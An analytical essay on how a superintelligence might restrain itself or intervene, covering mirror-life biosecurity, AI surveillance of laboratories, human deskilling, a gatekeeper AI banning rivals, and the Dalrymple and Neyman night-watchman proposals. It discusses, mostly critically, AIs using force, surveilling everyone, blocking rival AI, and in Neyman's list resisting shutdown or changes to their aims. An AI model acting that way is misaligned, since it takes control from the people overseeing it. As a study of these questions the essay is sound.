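Opposition to creating mirror life has spread quickly, though mostly through recommendations and promises. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to set "red lines". A month earlier, NTI and CACDA, an American and a Chinese non-governmental group, agreed that such organisms "should never be created" in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026).

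The United States went further in the summer of 2026, when the White House barred federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous biological research, including work on mirror life. According to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded work, and extending it to such work would need an act of Congress. No government has yet outlawed the creation of mirror life.

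People who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about how far research toward one should go. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) predicts that some scientists may still try to build one, because they reject the warnings against it, trust their own precautions or want a weapon.

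### Sewage, vaccines and clean air

A superintelligence could help at several points between the design of a microbe and the last infection. The table compares these kinds of help by how much they would intrude on people and what they could achieve.

| Rescue | Intrusion | Against a new virus | Against mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning from sewage | Very little | Gains days or weeks | Existing tests might miss them |
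| Free vaccine design | None, since people can refuse | Could save millions | Could protect people, but not wildlife |
| Cleaner indoor air | Little, if owners agree | Slows any airborne virus | No help outdoors |
| Watching laboratories | Loss of privacy | Could prevent release | Could prevent creation |
| Stopping a person | Force | Could prevent release | Could prevent creation |

Infected people shed traces of a virus into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. A sample from a city's treatment plant mixes the waste of many thousands of people, so it can reveal a new virus without identifying who has it. In some cities in early 2020, infections doubled about every three days. At that rate, a warning two weeks earlier would have let a city start responding when it had about one twenty-fifth as many infections. But governments must also act on the warning, and many did little with the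 weeks of notice they had in early 2020.

A free vaccine design would have saved only about two days in 2020, because the remaining months went mostly to trials and manufacturing. A superintelligence could help more by publishing vaccines against whole families of viruses years before an outbreak, so that companies could test them in advance, or by designing one that ordinary factories could make cheaply. Rich countries bought most of the early doses, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40 percent of its population by then.

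Cleaner air works without anyone having to identify the microbe. Building owners can install better filters, or lamps that give off far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disables microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups, the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity describes its work on these lamps and on disinfectant vapours. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, that 70 percent of infections happen in shared indoor spaces, and that the equipment prevents 80 percent of those. Each person would then infect

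3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 1.3

others. The epidemic would still grow, but slowly enough for modest extra precautions to stop it. The same equipment would reduce tuberculosis and influenza in ordinary years, and an AI could simply publish a cheap design for it.

None of these measures requires an AI to force anything on anyone, and they could greatly reduce deaths from an engineered virus. They would do much less against mirror bacteria, which could live outdoors and infect crops and wild animals. Kalra and colleagues conclude that people must prevent the first mirror organism from existing, because defence might become impossible as soon as an experiment creates one.

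### Watching laboratories

People already do some watching themselves. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous microbe. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that American rules require these checks only for federally funded science. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that would require DNA makers to check both the orders and the customers. An AI could do these checks at a company's request and tell customers about them, and an honest scientist would lose very little privacy.

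Screening can miss dangerous work, so an AI would need much broader surveillance to be sure of preventing a release. Because biologists use much the same equipment to study a disease as to make it more dangerous, the AI might have to read scientists' messages and watch their lab benches, including any in private homes.

The AI would also suspect innocent people. If a million people had the necessary skills, ten of them meant harm, and the AI wrongly suspected one innocent person in a thousand, it would suspect about 1,000 innocent people along with the ten. A superintelligence could make fewer mistakes, but probably only by watching everyone more closely.

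Bostrom discussed an extreme version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that if some future technology let almost anyone destroy a city, civilisation might survive only with far better policing, perhaps with everyone wearing a device that constantly recorded them. He did not recommend building such a system now, and warned that a tyrant could use it. A superintelligence that watched everybody would be just as dangerous if its aims were bad, and people could not stop it.

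Even much milder oversight has drawbacks. In 2025 the US government suspended 40 research projects while it reviewed dangerous pathogen work, and they remain suspended under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, fears the policy's vague wording could make it too strict or too loose. A superintelligence could judge each project more accurately and let the harmless ones continue, but scientists would still have to let it inspect their work.

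Consent could make some of this acceptable. Kalra and colleagues want the United States and China to restrain themselves together, with monitoring to show that both are doing so. They consider secrecy unworkable and likely to cause mistrust. If both governments asked an AI to inspect their laboratories, it would be helping on request, as it might with nuclear warheads, though individual scientists might still object.

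### Stopping one person

A night-watchman AI that guards boundaries, like the one Dalrymple proposed, should prevent the deliberate release of a microbe. But by Critch's measure, a microbe in a sealed flask has not yet affected anyone outside the laboratory. If the AI waited for a boundary violation, it would act only after the first infection. To act in time, it would have to stop someone who had so far only worked in a closed laboratory.

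Human law often restricts people before they have harmed anyone, if the risk to others is too great. Police can stop a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, and a tenant may not store explosives in a block of flats. An AI that followed the same principle would need to decide how much risk is too much. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill about 8,000 people on average. The scientist would bear almost none of that risk, and everyone else, like the distant victims of a nuclear war, would never have agreed to it.

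Well-meaning scientists can be dangerous for another reason, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 100 laboratories are able to build a mirror bacterium, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

One laboratory that wrongly judges an experiment safe could cause a pandemic, even if ninety-nine others decline to run it. This would be less likely if the laboratories shared their doubts before deciding, as scientists have begun to do with mirror life.

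A superintelligence could begin with the mildest step that might work. It could send the scientist evidence of the danger, and someone who had made an honest mistake would probably stop. If the scientist continued, it could tell the university or the police and leave any use of force to them. It would need to act itself only if they failed or there was no time. Locking a door might be enough to stop someone who is about to open a flask, and would intrude far less than the surveillance that revealed the plan.

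The power to intervene would also be easy to abuse. An AI permitted to stop dangerous experiments could call any experiment dangerous, including work on a rival AI. People might be unable to check its reasons, especially if a full explanation would teach others how to cause the disaster. They could limit the power to a short list of experiments that human scientists had already condemned, but then the AI could not act on dangers that only it understood.

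### When people disagree about protection

Suppose one biologist wants to build a mirror bacterium and almost everyone else wants her stopped. An AI that stops her has interfered with a human being. If it does nothing, billions of people face a risk they wanted it to remove. It can obey a rule against acting, but it cannot give everyone what they want, because people disagree about what it should do.

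Even people who know the subject disagree about mirror life. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), an account of an October 2025 workshop, describes polls of 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and others. It reports that some people see mirror life as an attractive platform for manufacturing or medicine, while others see it as a line nobody should cross. A superintelligence might settle the factual part of this dispute by publishing evidence. Experiments with mirror molecules and immune cells, for instance, could test the warning without anyone building a mirror bacterium. People would still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a new drug.

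An AI can offer a vaccine to those who want it and leave the others alone, though their refusal may still affect their neighbours. It cannot offer the same individual choice about mirror bacteria that spread through the soil of every continent, because allowing or preventing them affects everyone.

Governments could decide on people's behalf, but they might disagree too. If every country except one asked the AI to prevent mirror life, the AI would have to overrule that country or refuse all the others. Help on request therefore needs a rule about whose request counts when the same act would protect some people and restrict others. Requiring unanimous consent would let a single government block protection for the whole world. Majority rule would avoid that, but it could let a majority ban harmless research out of fear.

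An AI that never interferes does not have to choose such a rule, but the decision then falls to whichever laboratory is most willing to take the risk, rather than to humanity as a whole.

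## Lost skills and forbidden technology

An AI that left people alone could leave them worse off than if nobody had ever built it. It could do their work until they had forgotten how to do it, and then stop. It could also forbid the technology they would need to save themselves.

### An AI that stops running the economy

A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gave the example of an AI that runs the whole economy until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops. The commenter called this evil, but also described it as "respecting humans' boundaries".

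By Critch's measure of infiltration, the commenter is right about the boundaries. A starving man's body already shows that he will be weaker tomorrow, and learning that the bakery's machines have stopped adds almost nothing to that forecast. The measure therefore doesn't count a famine as infiltration, though it does count a bullet.

Roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make from air and natural gas. If nobody could restart those factories, billions might starve. A humanity that had never built the AI would still know how to run the factories.

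Lakin replied that breaking a promise of support would be theft. When Alice promises Bob something, she gives him "a piece of herself", and he makes plans that depend on it, so she cannot take it back on terms they never agreed to. Lakin is unsure this settles the matter. The theory might also need a rule to minimize the total number of violations, and Lakin dislikes how close that comes to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

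Suppose the AI sells electricity so cheaply that every human power company closes, but it never says whether it will continue. People assume it will, and the AI knows this. Lakin could call this an implied promise. Courts in many countries protect some people who relied on another party's conduct in this way, even without a signed contract.

The reply is weaker if the AI announces on its first day that it will leave in fifty years. People use it anyway, because a company that refuses cannot compete, and nobody trains people to take over its work. When the AI leaves on schedule, it has not deceived anyone or broken an agreement. But a child born in the forty-ninth year had no chance to prepare, and she will starve like everyone else.

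A rule from English and American law fits this case better, because it doesn't depend on a promise. A passer-by generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who takes charge of a helpless person must not abandon them in a worse position than before. If the same rule applied to the AI, it could stop supporting people only once they were at least as able to look after themselves as they were when it arrived. It might get them there by training engineers and handing over the power stations one at a time. How hard that would be depends on how much people forget.

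### Doctors, students and accountants without their tools

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

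Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards the rate was 22.4 percent with the AI off and 25.3 percent with it on, so even with help they did no better than they had alone a few months earlier.

The AI may not have caused all of this decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues, who adjusted for the patients' age and sex, had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points to this gap and suspects that the two groups of patients also differed in ways the adjustment missed. Doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, the most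 dangerous kind, per 100 examinations.

The Polish doctors also still had the AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the AI away altogether in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

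| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. However, the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

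Experiments with chatbots have found losses after a much shorter time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments that each lasted about 15 minutes. Some participants had a chatbot for most of the questions, but everyone answered the same three final questions without one. The table shows the results for those three questions.

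| Task | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak students could pass that test with the chatbot's help and stay in the experiment. The repeat fixed this and found a smaller difference in correct answers. Its difference in skipping could be due to chance. In the repeat, people who mostly asked the chatbot for answers got 65 percent right, and those who asked for hints got 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody tested participants again an hour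 or a day later.

The kind of help seems to matter in schools and workplaces too. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who had practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17 percent lower in an exam than classmates who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot was designed to make them work through the problem did about as well as those classmates. Tsipursky also reports that customer-support agents who had used an AI that suggested replies kept some of their gains when the system went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

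Few studies cover years of dependence on a technology. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This study is the closest match to the commenter's scenario, but it covers one small group of workers who could still ask other accountants for help.

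In the spring of 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the productivity of novice programmers fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced programmers saw no significant change. They had mostly learned to program before chatbots existed, which the next generation will not have done. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework scores rose after they adopted AI, while their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not assigned to use AI at random, so other differences may explain part of the result.

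### How dependence could spread

A profession can disappear when people stop training for it, even if its existing members forget nothing. Suppose engineers work from 25 to 65, with equal numbers at every age, and no one new trains. Half of them will have retired after 20 years and all of them after 40. If an AI ran the power stations for ten years and then left, plenty of working-age engineers would still know the work, but if it left after 40 years, only retired engineers and manuals would remain.

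*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might stop training. Once students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to spend years on training for it. As skilled people become scarce, companies need the AI sooner. A company that insists on human decisions may also lose to a competitor that doesn't. And companies can copy an AI by adding computing power, whereas every human expert needs years of training.

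Companies may want to keep some human skill in reserve in case the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) argues that this reserve gets harder to maintain as AI improves, because workers do less of the task themselves. At Google, AI already writes about three-quarters of new code, and engineers approve it. The engineers still understand much of that code because they spent years writing code by hand.

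In the commenter's example, one AI deliberately cuts off support. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose that support without anyone deciding to take it away. Farms and factories mostly serve people because people earn money and spend it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages. Companies might then find it more profitable to build data centres than to grow food, and land and energy could become too expensive for humans. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens and have less reason to look after them.

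People could vote to share out the wealth before this happened. Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies that had grown rich from AI would spend money to influence those votes. They also grant that people might remain comfortable for a long time while having less and less say in how the economy runs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

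By the time a superintelligence decides to leave people alone, they may already depend on weaker AI systems to run hospitals, farms and power grids. They could carry on if the superintelligence left those systems running, but if it switched them off, people could lose their food supply within weeks, even though the superintelligence had never grown any food for them.

### A ban on rival AI

An AI that spared people might switch those systems off to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence. Soares describes the danger of such a rival in *But why would the AI kill us?*. In the comments, Soares considers a future in which humanity is "shackled forever to a low tech level" but gives it a low probability.

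*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, one of which includes a similar AI. This "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence that interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from creating another. People have plenty of robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied". In another future, "1984", a human surveillance state bans research into creating superintelligence. Unlike the gatekeeper, such a government might one day be overthrown.

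A gatekeeper AI would use force to stop research, which strict non-interference rules out. It would also intervene more than a night-watchman AI that acts only on boundary violations, since a programmer training a new model may not have affected anyone else. People's losses would depend on how much it banned.

| What the AI forbids | What people could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Another superintelligence | Obtain cures and protection that only a superintelligence could provide |
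| Any AI close to human level | Use AI scientists to speed up their own medical research |
| Large numbers of advanced chips | Run detailed simulations of proteins, epidemics or the weather |
| Any technology that could threaten it | Launch large rockets or use nuclear explosives against an asteroid |

The ban could be narrow if the AI needed few resources to watch people. One commenter who replied to Soares estimates that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. The commenter also thinks an AI would need few resources to avoid holding people at a low level of technology. With that many police, the AI could check what people ran on their chips instead of taking the chips away. People would keep more of their technology but lose most of their privacy. A ban on chip factories would be much cruder, but it would require less spying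 in people's homes.

Even a narrow ban on building superintelligence, if permanent, would leave people to find every cure through ordinary research, and they might never find some of them. Without the ban, the harm from delayed cures would stop growing once people built a safe superintelligence of their own.

Bostrom's figures of 40 more years of life on average, or 1,400 if a superintelligence cures ageing, allow a rough comparison with a humanity that had never built one. Suppose that, without a ban, people would soon make an attempt with a chance s of curing everyone and a chance x of killing everyone, and that otherwise nothing would change. The ban shortens their life expectancy if

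1,400s + 40(1 − s − x) > 40

which simplifies to x < 34s. On this measure, the ban helps people only if the attempt is more than 34 times as likely to kill everyone as to cure them. With a 10 percent chance of each, life expectancy is 172 years without the ban and 40 with it.

Like Bostrom's, this calculation ignores everyone who would be born later. Someone who cared about them might welcome a ban at a far lower risk of extinction. The calculation also assumes that the AI enforcing the ban offers no cures. If the AI did, people could have the 1,400 years without taking the risk.

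### Whether the AI would owe people help

In 1983 a California appeal court considered a killing in a saloon. A customer saw someone threaten a man there, and went to a bar across the road to ask an employee to call the police or let him use the phone. The employee refused, and the threatened man was shot dead. The court held that the employee had no duty to go to the man's aid, but did have a duty to make the call or let the customer make it.

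An AI that ignored human research would be like a stranger who stays out of a fight. An AI that forbade people to build their own superintelligence would be more like an employee who refuses to let someone phone for help. In a 1993 article on withdrawing aid, the philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines that a firefighter places a net for someone jumping from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. McMahan concludes that the enemy has killed the jumper, even though the enemy did not start the fire.

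The comparison is imperfect because the phone worked and the net was already in place. People under a ban have no superintelligence yet, and might never have built a safe one. The ban takes away a chance of rescue that may be small, but it may be the only chance for someone dying of a disease that ordinary research cannot cure.

Robert Nozick, who popularized the night-watchman state, made a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a researcher who invents a cure and refuses to share it makes no one worse off, because other people can still get the same ingredients and try to find it themselves. But he thought a patent should not stop someone who later invents the same thing independently. Nozick had a very narrow view of what people owe one another, but even by his standard, an AI entitled to keep its cures to itself would not be entitled to stop people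 from developing their own.

The AI's ban may be justified, since the next superintelligence could kill everyone, but the AI would still have a duty to help the people it restricts. Even when a government is justified in locking down a household to contain a deadly infection, it must bring the family food because they cannot go out to buy any.

It is harder to say how much the AI would owe people, but a reasonable limit is whatever they could have done for themselves without the ban. An AI that prohibited large rockets would have to deflect asteroids, but not deliver malaria tablets, which people can already make and deliver. Banning another superintelligence would create a much larger obligation, since a safe one could have prevented most deaths. The AI could object that people would probably have failed to build one or would have used it badly. That might be a good argument against a demanding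 obligation, but publishing a cure for dementia would take a superintelligence almost no effort.

The superintelligent AI would owe people less if it relaxed the ban. It might let human scientists run a powerful AI on inspected computers for medical research, and stop them only if they tried to make that system capable of threatening it. People would then do more of the work themselves and keep more of their skills. If the superintelligent AI considered even this too dangerous, it would have to do the research itself or accept responsibility for deaths that people could have prevented without the ban.

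## Which deaths each form of restraint would prevent

In an ordinary year, almost as many people would die under a night-watchman AI as under strict non-interference. The night-watchman would prevent wars and deliberate attacks, which kill far fewer people than disease in most years but could kill billions in a bad one. Dalrymple and Neyman came up with the idea of a night-watchman AI independently and gave it different duties.

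### Dalrymple's scoring rule

In August 2022, Dalrymple described his night-watchman on Twitter as a single AI too powerful for anyone to overrule. Once it existed, everyone could have an AI of their own, because the night-watchman would keep those AIs from going to war. The drawback was that people would get no second chance if it ever failed.

He gave the AI a goal in the form of a score. Each citizen has a boundary score, which is 0 if nobody has violated that person's boundary and falls further below 0 the worse the violation is. The AI's own score is the lowest score of any citizen:

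U = min(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ)

Here bᵢ is the boundary score of citizen i. Suppose there are three citizens. Nobody is threatening Ana, so her score is 0. A thief is about to rob Ben, which would put him at −1, and kidnappers are about to seize Chloe, which would put her at −4. If the AI does nothing, its score is −4, and if it stops only the thief, its score is still −4 because of Chloe. If it stops only the kidnappers, its score rises to −1.

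Now suppose Ana dies of cancer. Nobody forced anything across her skin, so her boundary score is still 0 and the AI's score is the same as if she had lived. An AI that could cure cancer would therefore gain nothing by saving her or the ten million people who die of it every year.

The rule counts violations by anyone, including the AI, so using force is sometimes the better choice under it. If an officer is about to launch a missile that would put a million people at −10, the AI can lock him out of the control room. That might put him at −1, but the lowest score would then be −1 instead of −10. Dalrymple wrote in 2023 that a night-watchman would need to make credible threats of force, though perhaps only to defend boundaries, including the aggressors' own.

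Using the lowest score stops the AI from sacrificing one person for the convenience of millions, but it also makes the AI ignore how many people are harmed. A million people at −4 give the same score as one person at −4. If the AI cannot prevent one terrible crime, preventing milder ones elsewhere does not raise the score. Economists fix similar rules by comparing the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are equal, and so on up the list.

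Dalrymple's full rule also lowers a citizen's score if they lack basic access to natural resources. This might cover someone who goes hungry because volcanic haze has blocked the sunlight, but it would not cover a cancer patient with enough air, water and land, because a drug nobody has invented is not a natural resource.

Dalrymple has since become wary of goals like this. In Vals and davidad's 2026 dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he calls optimising for "single-dimensional measures of world-states" essentially "the root of all evil". He does not discuss his old rule there, but it reduces the state of the world to one number.

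### Survival without a full list of human values

The scoring rule was one attempt to act on Dalrymple's broader hope that a short list of conditions could rule out catastrophe. He calls this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.)

Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) gives a more exact version. People and AI systems would first build a detailed mathematical model of the world. People would then choose a set of features they could understand, each of which gives any course of events over a limited period a score of 0 or less. The hypothesis is that humanity very probably survives if all the scores stay near 0, and that an AI can very probably keep them there with technology within the reach of science.

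Dalrymple hopes to find a property Q that fits between two others:

everything people would want on full reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ not everyone dies

Each arrow means that the property on the left guarantees the one on the right. Q could be far easier to write down than everything people would want. It could also leave out much of that, such as a cure for cancer, because cancer does not threaten humanity's survival.

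The plan was meant to be temporary. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposes specifying "the absence of a catastrophe" and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would "buy humanity some time" to work out how to build an AI that pursues what people really want. The AI would also have a shutdown timer, so people could regularly change course.

How much harm comes from leaving out cancer depends on how long the temporary arrangement lasts. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet Dalrymple's 2022 proposal suggested that the AI's founders might set a time limit of some decades. Disease kills about 4.2 million people in four weeks and about 1.7 billion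 in 30 years. Going a month without cures might be reasonable to prevent extinction, but 30 years would be very hard to justify if the AI could safely have published the cures.

### Clean water, clean air and the status quo

Clean water and clean air need their own rules, which Dalrymple accepted in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* Thirst, like famine, can kill without any intrusion. An AI could divert a river to cool its computers, or use up the oxygen in the air, without pushing anything through anyone's skin.

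An added rule against spoiling the water would protect people only from the AI, while a duty to supply clean water, which the 2023 list suggests as a possible task, would also prevent deaths from diarrhoea. In a comment on his 2022 proposal, Dalrymple went further and suggested that everyone should have enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. An AI that had to guarantee this could not run the economy for a century and then let people starve, and it would have to feed people after a huge eruption.

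Another part of the 2023 design would discourage most rescues. Dalrymple wants to penalise the AI for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. The penalty should stop the AI from seizing control of things unrelated to its task. But the recovery of ten million cancer patients would also be a huge divergence, so an AI built this way might deliver the water and do nothing to improve the hospitals.

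A commenter doubted that the penalty could work, since anything the AI does will change the future in countless small ways. Dalrymple answers that the AI should treat human decisions as deeply uncertain. It could then best limit the divergence by not interfering with people, rather than by forcing them to behave as predicted. The commenter was still unsure how to put this into practice.

Dalrymple no longer expects to carry out the original plan. In 2024 he noted that Safeguarded AI, a programme he was running at the British research agency ARIA, had made the 2022 draft largely outdated. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI had since advanced so fast that the programme would broaden its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. He has now left ARIA, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026),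 and thinks the worldwide coordination that his plan assumed is out of reach. He now hopes for a coalition of well-behaved AIs, ideally with five to 31 centres of power, rather than a single guardian that nobody can overrule.

### Neyman's peacekeeper

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman imagines that people have learned to build AIs they can trust, but that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and may go to war over it. He suggests that the major powers build one AI together to keep the peace. They would first negotiate a written list of its duties and then verify that its developers had trained it on that list and had not hidden a back door. The AI would have to:

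- prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, watching people no more closely than this requires
- stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, or inspect the rival to make sure it is safe
- stop any country from claiming a large part of space too early, or from using AI to make a dictatorship permanent
- prevent extortion in negotiations between countries
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance.

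Neyman expects the AI to need very little force. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

The AI would leave ordinary murders to national police, and Neyman gives it no duties concerning disease, asteroids or earthquakes. It might also have to permit some wars. Neyman would regret exempting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but thinks China might not join without that exemption. The major powers could amend the AI's duties or retire it by consensus.

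About 600,000 people died in war and murder in 2023, most of them in murders that this AI would not try to stop. Preventing wars might save very roughly 150,000 to 200,000 lives in an ordinary year, slightly more than the number of people who die of disease in a day. The case for building this AI therefore depends on preventing much larger disasters.

Several commenters on the proposal feared the AI. One pointed out that a worldwide monopoly on violence is alarmingly close to worldwide authoritarianism, especially if the AI turns out to be corrupt or permanent. This commenter preferred better defensive technology, or several night-watchmen with separate territories so that people could move from one territory to another. Another could not see how an AI could be in charge of the world and still be "really chill".

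Others doubted that anyone could define the AI's job. They asked whether it would be an invasion if Chinese police officers went to Taiwan to arrest people, and which side the AI would protect if a government began a genocide and its victims tried to secede. Neyman's suggestions for unclear cases include having a panel of people decide, or having the AI simulate such a panel and do what it would have agreed. Commenters also doubted that powerful countries would give up invasion as a last resort. Countries bargain today knowing that war is possible, and one commenter asked what would take war's place if the AI banned it.

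Peace would not prevent every disaster, either. People could still gradually lose control of their economies to AI, or fall victim to superhuman propaganda. To prevent bioterrorism, the AI would have to watch people closely. One commenter suggested AI inspectors whose memories could be erased except for their findings about weapons. Another replied that once people accepted arbitrary searches for one purpose, somebody would be tempted to use them for others.

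The objection most relevant to deaths from disease is that the proposal may be too modest. One commenter argued that if people could build a superintelligence they trusted to disarm Russia, they might do better to build one that helped people flourish. Neyman would reply that people do not yet know what kind of future they want, and that a peacekeeper gives them time to find out without committing them to anything. This is a good reason not to let an AI design the future, but a much weaker reason to withhold a treatment for dementia, since very few people would need years of reflection to decide they wanted one.

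But the peacekeeper does not have to supply that treatment itself. Dalrymple would let everyone have an AI, and Neyman's night-watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely let other AIs become more capable. Under either plan, other AIs could work on cancer, and people might get most of the cures even if the peacekeeper did nothing but keep the peace.

### Whether an AI that follows rules would be safe

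William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI that obeys rules against harming people might still be unsafe. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge acts mainly by duties and prohibitions instead of by their results. D'Alessandro counts an AI as morally aligned only if it can judge almost anything it might do by plausible moral rules and is strongly guided by them. He counts it as safe if it is unlikely to harm people unduly, above all by causing human extinction, so an AI could be morally aligned without being safe.

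Many deontologists accept that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone, and one of his arguments begins with this principle.

1. A new person will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Anyone who helps to create that person causes both, and so does harm as well as good.
3. Harm is permissible only if the benefits are dramatically greater.
4. In a typical life, the benefits are not dramatically greater than the harms.
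5. Creating a new person is therefore wrong.

An AI that accepted this might refuse to help anyone have children. But it might expect people to make it help them settle the galaxy, which could bring 10²³ or more people into existence. It might then disable or sterilise the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid taking part in so great a wrong. If its rules forbade that, it could try to persuade people to stop having children. A superhumanly persuasive AI might only have to convince a small group of leaders.

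Dalrymple's scoring rule has a similar flaw. With citizens at 0, −1 and −4, a new baby can leave the lowest score at −4 or lower it, but can never raise it. An AI with this goal would never gain from a birth and would sometimes lose. Killing people would ruin its score, but it could persuade them to remain childless without that penalty.

D'Alessandro also discusses the "paralysis argument" of Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, which would lead an AI to something like strict non-interference. Almost any act slightly changes when people conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Whoever acts has partly caused all the harm in those children's lives, while someone who does nothing merely allows harm. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, the right course is to do as little as possible, so an AI should not publish a cure for malaria.

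Mogensen and MacAskill meant to challenge deontology and did not recommend paralysis. D'Alessandro prefers the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged beforehand, does not raise anyone's risk of harm. A tsunami warning changes which children are born, but it does not make any particular person more likely to suffer, so on this view the paralysis argument gives an AI no reason to withhold the warning.

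An absolute rule such as "never kill people" is an obvious repair, but almost every act has some tiny chance of killing someone, so an AI that had to avoid all such risk could not act at all. The rule could instead allow acts that are, say, 99.99 percent safe. The AI would then need further instructions for emergencies in which no act was that safe, since it must still prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction. Philosophers have proposed several ways to combine absolute rules with uncertainty, but D'Alessandro thinks none has won wide acceptance.

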